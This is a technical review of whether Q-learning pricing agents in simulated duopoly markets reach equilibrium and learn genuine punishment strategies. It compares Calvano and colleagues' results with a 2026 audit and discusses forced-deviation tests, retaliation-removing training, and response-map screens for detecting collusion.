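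## How close to equilibrium do trained pricing agents come?

Two teams tested frozen Q-learners from the same simulated market and reported seemingly incompatible results. Calvano and colleagues found that both sellers played best responses in about half of their sessions, and that the average loss from suboptimal play was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair among 1,024, and calculated that an agent could raise its profits by an average of 17.5 per cent by switching to a best response. The 0.2 and 17.5 per cent figures probably measure different things, although the published descriptions don't make it entirely clear what the first one measures.

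### The pricing game

In each period, two sellers choose prices simultaneously. Each pays 1 for every unit it sells. Customers regard the products as similar but not identical, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses many customers but not all of them. Under the usual formula for this, called logit demand, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

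units at prices p₁ and p₂, and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 2 stands for product quality, the final 1 for the option of buying nothing, and 0.25 for how strongly customers prefer one product to the other. If that last number were smaller, customers would switch more readily to the cheaper seller.

In the equilibrium of a single round, each seller charges about 1.473 and earns 0.223. If both charge the monopoly price of about 1.925, which maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.337. But a seller whose rival charges 1.925 could earn 0.412 by charging 1.66, so the sellers face much the same temptation as players in a prisoner's dilemma.

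The 15 available prices are evenly spaced between 1.43 and 1.97. With one period of memory, they give the 225 states. At the discount factor of 0.95, a constant profit has a present value of 20 times its per-period amount.

The collusion index places an outcome between the competitive and monopoly levels. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compute it from prices:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

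Calvano and colleagues use profits in the same formula and call the result the profit gain. The two versions differ for the same outcome because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 1.775, the index is 0.67 in prices and 0.86 in profits.

Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once the agents' policies had not changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this rule, taking between about 400,000 and several million periods depending on how slowly exploration declined.

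### Equilibrium play in the 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues look most closely at an experiment with 1,000 sessions, in which the average profit gain was 84.9 per cent. In 50.5 per cent of sessions, both agents passed their test for best responses on path, which they count as Nash equilibrium. This share depended on whether prices had settled at a constant level.

| Final prices | Share of sessions | Share of these in Nash equilibrium | Average loss on path |
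|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64.3% | 67.2% | 0.1% |
| Two-period cycle | 23.8% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| All sessions | 100% | 50.5% | 0.2% |

Some of the shortfall in the two-period cycles may arise because the agents have to pass the test in two states instead of one. The longer cycles look more like failed coordination. Sessions in equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85.4 per cent, almost the same as the overall average, so the high profits did not come only from the sessions that failed the test.

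The results were weaker off path. The average loss over all 225 states was 1.8 per cent, and it was no lower in the sessions that passed the on-path test. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues plot the share of states in which both agents best respond to each other. It ranges from roughly 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the learning rate and how fast exploration fades. Subgame perfection requires 100 per cent, which the agents almost never reached. Calvano and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the agents learn by trial and error and seldom visit most of these states.

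Equilibrium play was much less common when exploration faded quickly, but the average on-path loss never exceeded 1.2 per cent at any of the 10,000 combinations of learning settings tested.

The number of sellers had a less regular effect. With three sellers and unchanged learning settings, 18.4 per cent of sessions passed the on-path test, and slower learning with more exploration raised this to 30.6 per cent. With four sellers, 71.7 per cent passed, even though each agent's table had over 750,000 entries and exploration reached very few of them. A high pass rate is therefore not good evidence that agents have explored the alternatives and found them worse.

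### Sellers that take turns

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, tested Q-learners in a smaller game with a measure that is easier to interpret. Two sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices, and each responds only to the other's current price. All customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. In the baseline, the sellers choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, so each agent has 7 states and a table of 49 entries, compared with 3,375 in the simultaneous game.

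At the end of each run, Klein divided the agent's own estimate of its discounted profit by the discounted profit a best response to the rival would earn. A ratio of 1 means the agent is playing a best response. The measure covers the agent's whole future, including any plan to lead the rival into states it would otherwise never visit. Because the numerator is the agent's estimate, the ratio is reliable only once learning has settled, and Klein reduced exploration almost to zero by the end of each run.

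After 500,000 periods, the ratio averaged about 0.97, and 667 of 1,000 runs were in Nash equilibrium to within 0.00001. Because those runs had almost no shortfall, the others must have fallen short by around 9 per cent on average. Klein classed all 667 as collusive because their profits were above his competitive benchmark, and 241 of them reached the monopoly outcome. So Q-learners can reach an equilibrium that passes the full best-response test, at least in a very small game.

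None of these equilibria is subgame perfect, and more training would not change that. The subgame-perfect equilibria that Maskin and Tirole identified in this game for patient sellers require a seller to choose its price at random in some states. A trained Q-learner always picks the price with the highest estimated value, so Klein concluded that it could not learn them.

Nash equilibrium became much rarer on a finer price grid, and with 25 prices almost no runs reached it. Instead, prices fell gradually and then jumped back up, and the same seller always raised its price first, at a cost to itself. The other seller benefited and was usually playing a best response, while the seller that raised its price first was not.

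The finer grid leaves each agent with less experience of each choice. Klein's schedule gives well over 100 random updates per entry with 7 prices and fewer than 15 with 25 prices, counted by the same method that gives about 20 in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. But the subgame-perfect price cycles in this game require agents to randomise on the equilibrium path, so a lack of exploration may not be the only cause.

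### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso returned to the simultaneous game with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs for 2 million periods each, moving each pair to a random state every 10,000 periods. They then applied the exact best-response calculation to the frozen policies.

The average collusion index was 0.668 measured in prices. If both sellers charged the corresponding price, the index measured in profits would be about 0.86, close to the 0.849 that Calvano and colleagues reported, so the two teams' agents colluded to a very similar degree on average.

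From the states where the agents had settled, a best response would have increased an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, with a median of 16.2 per cent and a maximum of 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and in only one pair both agents were.

A gain of 17.5 per cent is large in this market. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period, and a 17.5 per cent gain would add 0.056, about half the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Undercutting a rival that always charged 1.78 would bring only about 10 per cent, so a best response worth 17.5 per cent would have to get the rival to charge more than 1.78 at least some of the time. If one seller charges much more than the other, it could gain over 17.5 per cent just by undercutting, because it sells so little to begin with.

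The agent with the most to gain, 93.7 per cent, must have been earning no more than it would under competition. No seller can earn more than about 0.427 in a period, even when its rival charges the highest price on the grid, so this agent was earning 0.22 or less.

### What does the 0.2 per cent measure?

The Q-loss of Calvano and colleagues could be either of the one-decision measures described earlier, which are the loss with optimal play afterwards and the gain from changing one price once and then returning to the old policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it as the second. It could also be the total gain from a best response, as in the audit.

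Both one-decision measures can be small even when nothing deters a price cut. Suppose that both sellers charge 1.78 in every state, so neither punishes a cut. An agent that permanently cut its price to 1.62 would earn about 10 per cent more. Cutting it for one period would add 0.031 to future profits worth 6.4, a gain of about 0.5 per cent. If the Q-loss measures this kind of gain, an average of 0.2 per cent is not especially small. Since about half of the sessions had no loss, the others must have averaged roughly 0.4 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent for sellers that never punish.

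In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues define the Q-loss as the percentage difference between what an agent could earn by playing a best response and what it actually earns, which suggests that it measures the total gain. They also conclude in the paper that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained agents. That conclusion would follow from a small total gain, but not from a small gain to changing one price once.

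Their use of linear equations suggests the opposite, because the Bellman equation for a best response is linear only if the agent's later actions are fixed in advance. But a standard way to find a best response is to solve a series of such linear systems, improving the policy after each one, so the use of linear equations doesn't settle the question either.

It remains unclear which of the three quantities the published figure of 0.2 per cent refers to. The replication package, *Data and Code for: "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), includes the original code. Calculating all three quantities for the same trained policies would show which one matches.

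| If the 0.2 per cent is | The total gain would be | A session with zero loss would be |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain from a best response | 0.2% | In Nash equilibrium |
| The loss per decision, with optimal play afterwards | About 4% | In Nash equilibrium |
| The gain from one change, then the old policy | Not determined by the on-path figure | Not necessarily in Nash equilibrium |

The 4 per cent in the second row is 20 times 0.2 per cent, by the loss identity in the previous section.

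### Can the two sets of results be reconciled?

Converting between per-decision and total losses would bring the two averages closer, but it can't explain the difference in how often the agents reached equilibrium, because a loss of zero is zero in either unit. If the 2020 test by Calvano and colleagues allowed for optimal play after the first change, about half of their sessions were in Nash equilibrium by the same standard that only one of the 1,024 audited pairs met. Either the two teams' agents learned very different policies, or the 2020 test did not allow for such play.

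Differences in training might explain the different policies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million periods, whether or not a pair had met the original stopping rule. Calvano and colleagues report that sessions with a faster decay of exploration, β = 10⁻⁵, lasted 850,000 periods on average, by which point the agents chose at random about 0.02 per cent of the time. At the slower decay in their main experiment, exploration takes about 2.1 million periods to fall that far. If the audit used that slower decay, stopping at 2 million periods would cut off many sessions early. The moves to a random state every 10,000 periods could also have disturbed pairs that were close to settling, although they gave the agents some extra experience off path.

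To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without the random restarts and with the original stopping rule. The average best-response gain fell to 10.4 per cent, which they take as a sign that fuller training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. I would not put much weight on the size of the fall, because it comes from only ten agents and individual gains in the main population ranged from zero to 93.7 per cent.

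Even so, an average of 10.4 per cent is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 0.2 per cent in the 2020 sessions. If the total gain in those sessions was zero about half the time and tiny otherwise, ten agents trained in the same way would be very unlikely to average close to 10 per cent. A sample this small could more easily produce an average of 4 per cent. An unnoticed difference between the two teams' programs could also explain the discrepancy.

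The remaining explanation is that the two teams allowed for different deviations. If the Q-loss is the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old policy, an agent can have zero loss on path and still gain by continuing to deviate, as the always-cooperate agent facing win-stay lose-shift did. A total gain of 17.5 per cent would then require one-step gains along the deviator's path to average only about 0.9 per cent of the value of the future, half the average loss of 1.8 per cent that Calvano and colleagues report over all states. Their figure would therefore be more than high enough to allow a best-response gain as large as the one in the audit.

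In one set of forced-deviation tests, a one-period price cut reduced the seller's discounted profits in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such a cut lost money in 92 per cent of their pairs, even though a best response would have brought large gains. These tests don't show whether a different policy would earn more, because the seller returns to its learned policy after the cut.

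This makes the one-change reading the most plausible of the three, despite the definition in the appendix. It would explain both the high pass rate in 2020 and the large gains in the five-pair rerun without assuming the two teams' agents behaved very differently. Training still seems to matter, since Calvano and colleagues found equilibrium play more often when exploration lasted longer.

More training might bring the audited agents closer to equilibrium, but it would take a long time relative to how quickly the sellers discount future profit. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) finds that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 200 periods away is worth less than 1/25,000 of the same profit today, and these agents train for millions of periods.

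### Near equilibrium under each measure

At the prices they settle on, the agents trained by Calvano and colleagues are near equilibrium in the sense that an agent can gain little by changing one price and then resuming its old policy. Isolated experiments late in training would therefore rarely reveal a better price. This measure doesn't show how much a seller could earn by planning several price changes in advance.

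If the 0.2 per cent is the loss per decision, assuming optimal play afterwards, the same agents could gain around 4 per cent in total. Whether that is near equilibrium depends on the tolerance, but the result would be much stronger, because the half of sessions with no loss would be in Nash equilibrium. If the 0.2 per cent is the total gain, the agents are very close to Nash equilibrium, and the audit must have produced a different kind of policy.

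By the total measure, the audited agents are not near equilibrium. On average, they could raise their profits by about a sixth against the partners they trained with. Klein's seven-price agents did much better by a similar measure, with two-thirds of runs in equilibrium, so Q-learning does not always do as poorly as it did in the larger game.

The trained agents in both games also fall short of subgame perfection. Many of their responses to a deviation would therefore not maximise profit, even in sessions where the agents have no reason to deviate on path.

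## Does retaliation after a forced deviation show a punishment strategy?

Researchers usually test trained sellers for punishment by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period and recording how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues saw retaliation in this test and base much of their case for learned collusion on it. Others have reproduced the retaliation, so the dispute is over what it means.

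### How the test works

The tester freezes both policies and lets play run until prices settle. In the next period, the tester overrides one agent's choice and makes it charge a lower price, usually the one that would earn it the most in that period. The rival keeps following its own policy, and the deviating agent returns to its policy one period later. The tester records both prices until they settle again, then compares the deviator's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut. When a pair of agents had settled into a price cycle, Calvano and colleagues repeated the test from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

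In these sessions, the rival usually cut its own price in the period after the deviation. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods, and the deviator lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. Whether the deviator's cut was large or small, the rival lowered its price from a settled 1.78 to about 1.54, and the deviator charged slightly more than that on average. Five-period cuts led to a similar pattern. None of the agents played grim trigger, which is unsurprising, because a single random price early in training would have ended cooperation between two agents playing it.

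A rough calculation shows why the cut loses money. At a settled price of 1.78, the best one-period cut, to 1.62, adds 0.031 to a seller's profit of 0.322. If both sellers then charge 1.54, the deviator earns 0.252, so it loses about twice what it gained in that period alone. If prices then rise through 1.62, 1.66, 1.70 and 1.74, the discounted losses total about 0.15. The deviator ends up 0.12 worse off, or about 2 per cent of the value of its future profits. The gain from cutting is so small in this market that almost any joint fall in prices outweighs it, even a single period with both sellers at 1.62.

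In the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel objected that averages over many sessions could hide many sessions without such retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since counted the outcomes in 1,024 pairs. After the forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to where they had settled before the cut in 1,006. The cut lost money in 946 pairs. On average, it brought an immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208.

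In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) found no punishment when they applied the test to agents that had settled on high prices despite giving almost no weight to future profit. These agents had explored differently, starting from very optimistic estimates of every price's value. The result shows that high prices alone do not produce the retaliation pattern.

### Does overshooting rule out a mechanical return?

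After one seller makes a small price cut, both sellers cut further in the next period. For example, if one seller drops its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both then fall to about 1.54 before recovering. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and treat it as evidence of punishment. They argue that a stable system merely returning to rest after a disturbance would be unlikely to move further away first.

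This is a good argument against smooth adjustment, in which each price moves part of the way back every period, but a Q-learner's policy does not have to be smooth. Each state has its own row in the table, so the price an agent chooses after 1.78 and 1.74 can be unrelated to the one it chooses after 1.78 and 1.78. If each agent's price in every off-path state were a random draw from the 15 available prices, it would charge 1.70 on average after any deviation. After a cut to 1.74, both prices would on average fall further, even though neither agent had learned to punish.

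Early training might explain a fall to 1.54, though random choices would not. *Artificial Collusion* shows that while the rival chooses at random, the most profitable price is 1.58 in every state. An agent that seldom revisited a state after that phase could still prefer a price near 1.58 there. Two such agents would drop to about 1.58 after a deviation of any size. That price is one step on the price grid from the 1.54 that Calvano and colleagues observed.

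This explanation is a conjecture and probably incomplete. Random picks alone gave each entry about 20 updates, and some came after the rival had begun to respond to past prices. In the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, the rival's price fell by 0.303 on average, to about 1.47, well below 1.58. Overshooting therefore rules out a smooth drift back to the settled price, but it does not show that the agents learned to price low because doing so deters cuts.

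Whether a policy punishes a deviation depends on what it does afterwards. Low prices cost the deviator money whether the policy learned them as a threat or retained them from early training. Their origin does matter for the claim that agents keep their prices high because they have learned that cuts bring retaliation.

Calvano and colleagues offer another sign of genuine collusion. Across their combinations of learning settings, the rival cut its price by a larger percentage where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76. Part of this correlation could be arithmetic. If rivals drop to roughly the same low price wherever they start, those starting higher will cut more. Calvano and colleagues remark that the average policy across sessions would be almost flat, at fairly competitive prices, which suggests that something like this happens.

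### Sellers also retaliate against price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow forced price rises as well as cuts. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium and penalise departures from those outcomes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test of a forced price rise by making one seller charge the monopoly price. In 960 of 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price in response, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut.

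If one seller raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 while the other stays at 1.78, the first seller's profit for the period falls from 0.322 to 0.260 and the other's rises to 0.396. The other seller has no reason to deter this increase, so starting a price war in response looks like a mistake, or at least like a reaction to any disturbance.

In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes upward moves. They are right that such a response can be part of an equilibrium, and Epivent and Lambin agree. In the pricing game, for example, each seller could follow the rule of charging 1.78 if the two prices matched in the last period and 1.54 if they did not. If one seller alone then raises or lowers its price, both charge 1.54 for one period and return to 1.78.

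At δ = 0.95, two sellers following this rule are in subgame-perfect equilibrium. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 gains 0.031 but loses 0.067 in the next period. After a mismatch, a seller that refuses to charge 1.54 gains at most 0.002 and triggers another period of low prices, in which it again loses 0.067. The rule even overshoots after a small cut. It is related to win-stay lose-shift, which *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) identifies as the strategy of the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market.

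The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the upward test proves the agents are not colluding. It does not show that they are colluding, because a learned policy can share this feature with grim trigger without being part of an equilibrium. The reply also does not explain why agents that learn by trial and error would come to punish price rises, which Calvano and colleagues themselves find puzzling.

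The trained agents had enough memory to represent a rule that responds only to price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote such a rule by hand, using the same 225 states. It charges the competitive price only when the rival's last price was below a threshold. When a scripted rival undercut it for five periods, it punished for exactly five periods and then returned to the high price. Yet almost none of the trained pairs behaved as if they had learned a rule of this kind.

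### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel constructed a pair of policies that passes the forced-deviation test even though one seller could profit by deviating. Their example in *Artificial Collusion* uses the same market with only two prices, the monopoly price of 1.925 and the competitive price of 1.473. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns 0.118.

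Both sellers charge the high price unless seller 1 alone charged the low price in the previous period. If a tester forces seller 1 to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Seller 1 gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27.

But seller 1 never reacts to a price cut by seller 2. Seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period, 9 per cent more than it earns by following its policy. A tester who forces only seller 1 to deviate will see retaliation, recovery and an unprofitable cut, even though the pair is not in equilibrium.

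Forcing seller 2 to cut its price as well would expose the problem, so anyone running the test should force each agent in turn. Even then, the test can still miss a profitable deviation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, except that they cooperate after mutual defection. If either agent defects once and then follows its policy, the two take turns defecting from then on. The deviator's total is 26.3, compared with 30 for continued cooperation, so the deviation looks unprofitable whichever agent is forced. Yet either agent could earn 31.05 by defecting in every round, just as it could against win-stay lose-shift. Cooperation does not resume after the forced defection, but someone who compared only profits would wrongly conclude that neither agent could gain by deviating.

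In the two-price simulations reported in *Artificial Collusion*, about 53 per cent of runs ended in pairs of policies that were not equilibria, and 41 per cent ended with both sellers playing win-stay lose-shift.

### Three claims that the test can run together

"The sellers punish deviations" can mean several things, and the audited pairs give very different results for each.

| Claim | How to check it | Pairs that satisfy it, of 1,024 |
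|---|---|---|
| The rival responds to the cut | Record its price after the cut | 1,013 |
| The cut loses money | Compare the deviator's discounted profit with and without it | 946 |
| Neither agent has any profitable deviation | Compute a best response to each frozen policy | 1 |

Only the last claim describes an equilibrium. The second is enough to show that the pair punishes the deviation the tester chose. Calvano and colleagues tested every available one-period price cut and found that almost all of them lost money too. But because the deviator then returned to its old policy, their test could miss a profitable longer plan, as in the earlier example of an agent that always cooperates against win-stay lose-shift. In the audited pairs, a best response gained 17.5 per cent on average.

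The test would be exact if, after the forced deviation, the deviator played a best response to the rival's frozen policy instead of returning to its own policy. In the 15-price game, the tester would have to try 14 alternative prices for each agent in each settled state.

A trained agent can also find deviations that the standard test misses. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that a learning agent exploited a collusive rival when the competitors' policies stayed fixed. Its deviation was more complicated than a single undercut.

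### Does removing retaliation bring prices down?

If retaliation keeps prices high, removing it should lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja tried this with CURB, a training method that reduces an agent's reward the more its behavior depends on whether its rival has just defected. A defection is a price below the rival's recent median. CURB measures this dependence by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the agent chooses each price after a defection and after cooperation, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. The distance is 0 for an agent that ignores its rival and 1 for an agent that always charges 1.78 after cooperation and 1.54 after a defection.

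It also adds artificial experience to make undercutting look more attractive. Every 100 periods, each agent's table receives five updates in which the agent undercuts a cooperating rival and the rival does not retaliate.

Without any intervention, the collusion index, measured in profits, averaged 0.88 over 20 runs. Combining the penalty, at a weight of 0.2, with the artificial experience lowered the index to 0.003, and both sellers charged almost exactly the competitive price. At that weight, the penalty alone lowered the index only partly, and the artificial experience alone barely changed it. Sivachandran and Paleja also ran a separate forced-deviation test on agents trained with the penalty alone at a weight of 0.5, and the rival no longer responded to the price cut.

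The fall in prices under the full method is weak evidence that retaliation had sustained them, because we would also expect prices to fall if a stable habit had sustained them. An agent in such a habit keeps its price high because its table undervalues some deviation, so a method that raises the estimated value of undercutting could break the habit.

The penalty alone gives a cleaner comparison, because it acts on retaliation without adding experience of undercutting. But the published comparison of the two components uses a weight of 0.2, while the forced-deviation test uses 0.5, so the test doesn't show whether retaliation survived at 0.2. If it disappeared, something else kept prices partly elevated. If some of it survived, the partial fall in prices is harder to interpret. Sivachandran and Paleja accept that prices could stay high without retaliation, since two agents might each settle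 on always charging the monopoly price. They added the artificial experience to deal with that case.

Artificial experience alone did not bring prices down, which counts against the simplest habit explanation, that the agents only need to try undercutting more often. Each agent received about 150,000 artificial updates over 3 million periods. Updates that start from settled prices are accurate, because a rival cannot respond to a cut until the next period, so the agents had plenty of extra information about the immediate profit from undercutting. The result fits the finding that a single cut usually loses money. It doesn't rule out a habit that survives because the profitable deviation takes several well-chosen steps, since practising the first step would not reveal the profit from the rest.

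Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that, with a large enough penalty, no equilibrium with real punishments can be a resting point of learning. Their experiments fall outside this guarantee because they used a penalty weight of at most 0.5. On their scale, where monopoly profit is 1, the proof requires a weight of at least about 1, and roughly 30 for a punishment as costly as the average one in the audit.

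Another problem with the proof is that its penalty is a constant that does not depend on the agent's current price, so it does not change which price has the highest Q-value. It is therefore unclear why a Q-learner, which compares one action at a time, would abandon a punishment. The analysis also assumes that colluding agents play one of Abreu's penal codes, which are subgame-perfect equilibria, but trained pricing agents very rarely reach subgame perfection.

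Calvano and colleagues removed retaliation more drastically by taking away the agents' memory, and profits fell to only slightly above the level that the coarse price grid would produce under competition. High prices in the baseline game therefore seem to depend on the agents' ability to react to the past. But removing memory also shrinks each agent's table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the average entry gets 225 times as many updates. This should also make it easier for agents to escape a bad habit, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the explanations either.

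Calvano and colleagues also tested a variation in which one seller entered and left the market at random. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The average profit gain fell below 60 per cent but stayed far above the competitive level. At least in that setting, effective punishment of one-period cuts cannot account for all of the extra profit.

A more direct experiment would be to take a trained pair and edit only the rival's off-path responses, so that it kept charging its settled price after any deviation. The other agent would then resume learning and exploring against this edited rival, while a copy of it did the same against the original. If only the agent facing the edited rival began to undercut, retaliation had been deterring it. If both began undercutting equally quickly, a lack of exploration would better explain the high prices.

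## How much can be inferred from response maps or from records of play?

A forced deviation shows how a trained pair responds to one disturbance. When the agents store their policies in tables, a tester can work out the response to every disturbance by drawing the pair's response map. Calvano and colleagues drew such maps and saw further signs of punishment in them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the maps of their own pairs and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A competition authority is usually worse placed than either team, because it has only a record of past prices.

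### How a response map works

In the games described so far, the state is the pair of actions from the last round. Two frozen policies each choose one action in every state, and those two actions make up the next state. We can therefore draw exactly one arrow from each state to the state that follows it, though many arrows may lead into the same state.

Because the number of states is finite, following the arrows eventually leads back to a state already visited, and play repeats from then on. Every starting state therefore leads either to a fixed point, whose arrow points back to itself, or to a cycle of several states. Both are attractors, and the basin of an attractor is the set of states that lead to it.

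The prisoner's dilemma has only four states, so its maps are easy to describe. If both agents play grim trigger, mutual cooperation leads to itself and the other three states lead to mutual defection, so the cooperative basin contains one state. If both play tit-for-tat, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are fixed points, and the two states in which only one agent defected lead to each other in a cycle. If both play win-stay lose-shift, all four states lead to mutual cooperation, but the two in which only one agent defected pass through mutual defection first. If both always cooperate, all four states lead directly to mutual cooperation.

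Of these four pairs, only grim trigger is subgame perfect with the usual payoffs, and its cooperative basin is tied with tit-for-tat's as the smallest. The pair that always cooperates has the largest possible basin, and its players have by far the most to gain from deviating.

### Trained pairs return from almost anywhere

Calvano and colleagues found that in 92 per cent of sessions, all 225 states led to the prices the agents had settled on. In 98 per cent, fewer than three states failed to do so. In one session they examined in detail, the routes back to the settled prices took 6 steps on average and 18 at most, and most passed through a few gateway states. Prices first moved towards a low level and then climbed, whether one seller or both had departed from the settled prices. They concluded that the agents restart cooperation only after a punishment phase.

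The 2026 audit found much the same geometry. In 914 of 1,024 pairs (89.3 per cent), a single basin covered all 225 states. To see how much of this was due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built another 1,024 pairs with random values in their Q-tables and gave both groups the same forced deviation.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
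| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after the deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |

Random tables return so often because most states in a random map usually lead to the same attractor. If each of 225 states leads to a state chosen at random, the map has about 3.3 attractors on average, and the largest basin covers roughly three-quarters of the states. A disturbed pair is therefore likely to land in the basin it started from. A return to the old prices is thus weak evidence of learning, although a return from every state, in about five steps, does depend on training.

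Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the return over-determined. If every state leads to the same attractor, play will come back after a price cut, a price rise or a simultaneous change by both sellers, so the return cannot be a response to any one of these in particular. They also report that 94.2 per cent of trained pairs' returns ended at a collusion index above 0.3, compared with 68.2 per cent for random tables. The figure for random tables is that high because the competitive price lies near the bottom of the price grid, so most random prices count as fairly collusive.

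Their argument is sound about where prices end up, but the profit from a deviation depends on the path prices take to get there. A five-period price war costs the deviator the same amount whether or not prices were bound to recover afterwards. A global basin therefore shows that the recovery is not selective, but the low prices on the way back may still deter deviations.

Global return may also be less common among other kinds of agent. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) draws a similar map for two neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices, so a tester can only sample starting points. In the one representative run it plots, play returned to one of two fixed points.

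### Could the table have held a punishment rule?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a table with 225 states can hold a real punishment strategy by writing two into it. The table's size therefore doesn't explain why the audit found none. One strategy is the forgiving rule described earlier, which punishes a price cut for as long as the rival keeps cutting. The other is a version of grim trigger. It switches to the competitive price after a cut and stays there whenever its own last price was the competitive one, so the agent can tell from its own past price that a punishment is under way. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped, this rule started punishing and never stopped.

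The table is evidently large enough, but it is less clear that a trained pair should have learned either rule. If both sellers used the forgiving rule, one price cut would start an endless alternation of cuts, as it does between two tit-for-tat agents. If both used the grim rule, one cut would end high prices permanently. Neither pair would have a global basin, and agents that still choose at random now and then would lose a lot of profit under either rule. We would therefore expect these rules to be missing from tables trained with exploration, as they are, whether or not the agents had learned some other way to punish.

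### Bottlenecks as a sign of collusion

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, are more hopeful about what response maps can reveal. They imagine an authority that can query a firm's frozen policy for the price it would set in each state, but doesn't know the firm's costs, the demand for its product or the competitive price. They look for signs of collusion in the map's pattern of arrows alone, with no prices marked.

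Eschenbaum and Meylahn began with a version of the pricing game small enough to list every equilibrium. Sellers choose among the competitive price, the monopoly price and the midpoint between them, which gives nine states. As the discount factor varies, a total of 101 different pairs of policies are Nash equilibria. They sorted these pairs by the price at the attractor with the largest basin and compared their maps.

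Of the measures they compared, they recommend two as the main screen for collusion. The first, maximum betweenness, measures how strongly the routes back to the attractor pass through a single state. It is the highest count, among states outside the attractor, of the states whose route to the attractor passes through a given state, including that state itself. The second, attractor in-degree, is the number of arrows that lead into the attractor, including its own. If the attractor is a cycle, this number is the average over the states in the cycle.

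In their simplest competitive equilibrium, both sellers charge the lowest price whatever happened before. All nine states, including the attractor itself, lead directly to the attractor, so its in-degree is 9. No state lies on another's route, so maximum betweenness is 1. In their simplest collusive equilibria, seven states lead to a punishment state in which both sellers charge the lowest price, and that state leads to the high-price attractor. Only the punishment state and the attractor itself lead directly to the attractor, so its in-degree is 2. The routes from all eight states outside the attractor include the punishment state, so maximum betweenness is 8.

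| Price at the main attractor | Competitive | Midpoint | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 28 | 48 | 25 |
| Average maximum betweenness | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 |
| Average attractor in-degree | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 |
| Average share of states in the main basin | 75% | 96% | 100% |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that the first column is misleading, because 27 of the 28 equilibria that look competitive are grim triggers. Each keeps a high price as long as nobody deviates. But the high-price state has a small basin, and the measures describe only the largest one. A pair of sellers could therefore charge high prices indefinitely, backed by a credible threat, and still be classified as competitive.

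This also affects how to read the 0.94 correlation between maximum betweenness and the collusion index across the 101 equilibria. Only one equilibrium in the competitive group has no collusive branch, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between punishments that end and punishments that don't. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead took the measures from the attractor with the highest price, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell almost to zero, and the correlation for attractor in-degree weakened from −0.83 to −0.69.

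They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in a game with 15 prices, using discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95 so that some pairs would end up near competitive prices. Across all pairs, the profit-based collusion index had correlations of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with attractor in-degree and 0.57 with the average number of steps to the attractor. Another learning algorithm, in a game with five prices, produced correlations of 0.66, −0.41 and 0.55. Grim triggers were not a problem here, because the learned pairs almost never had a collusive attractor outside the main basin.

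The size of the basin hardly mattered among the 1,800 pairs (correlation 0.14). Impatient agents that had learned nearly competitive prices had 1.1 attractors on average, about as few as the audited pairs. The new results support Lopes de Moraes and De Losso on this point, since a global basin is common whether or not prices are high.

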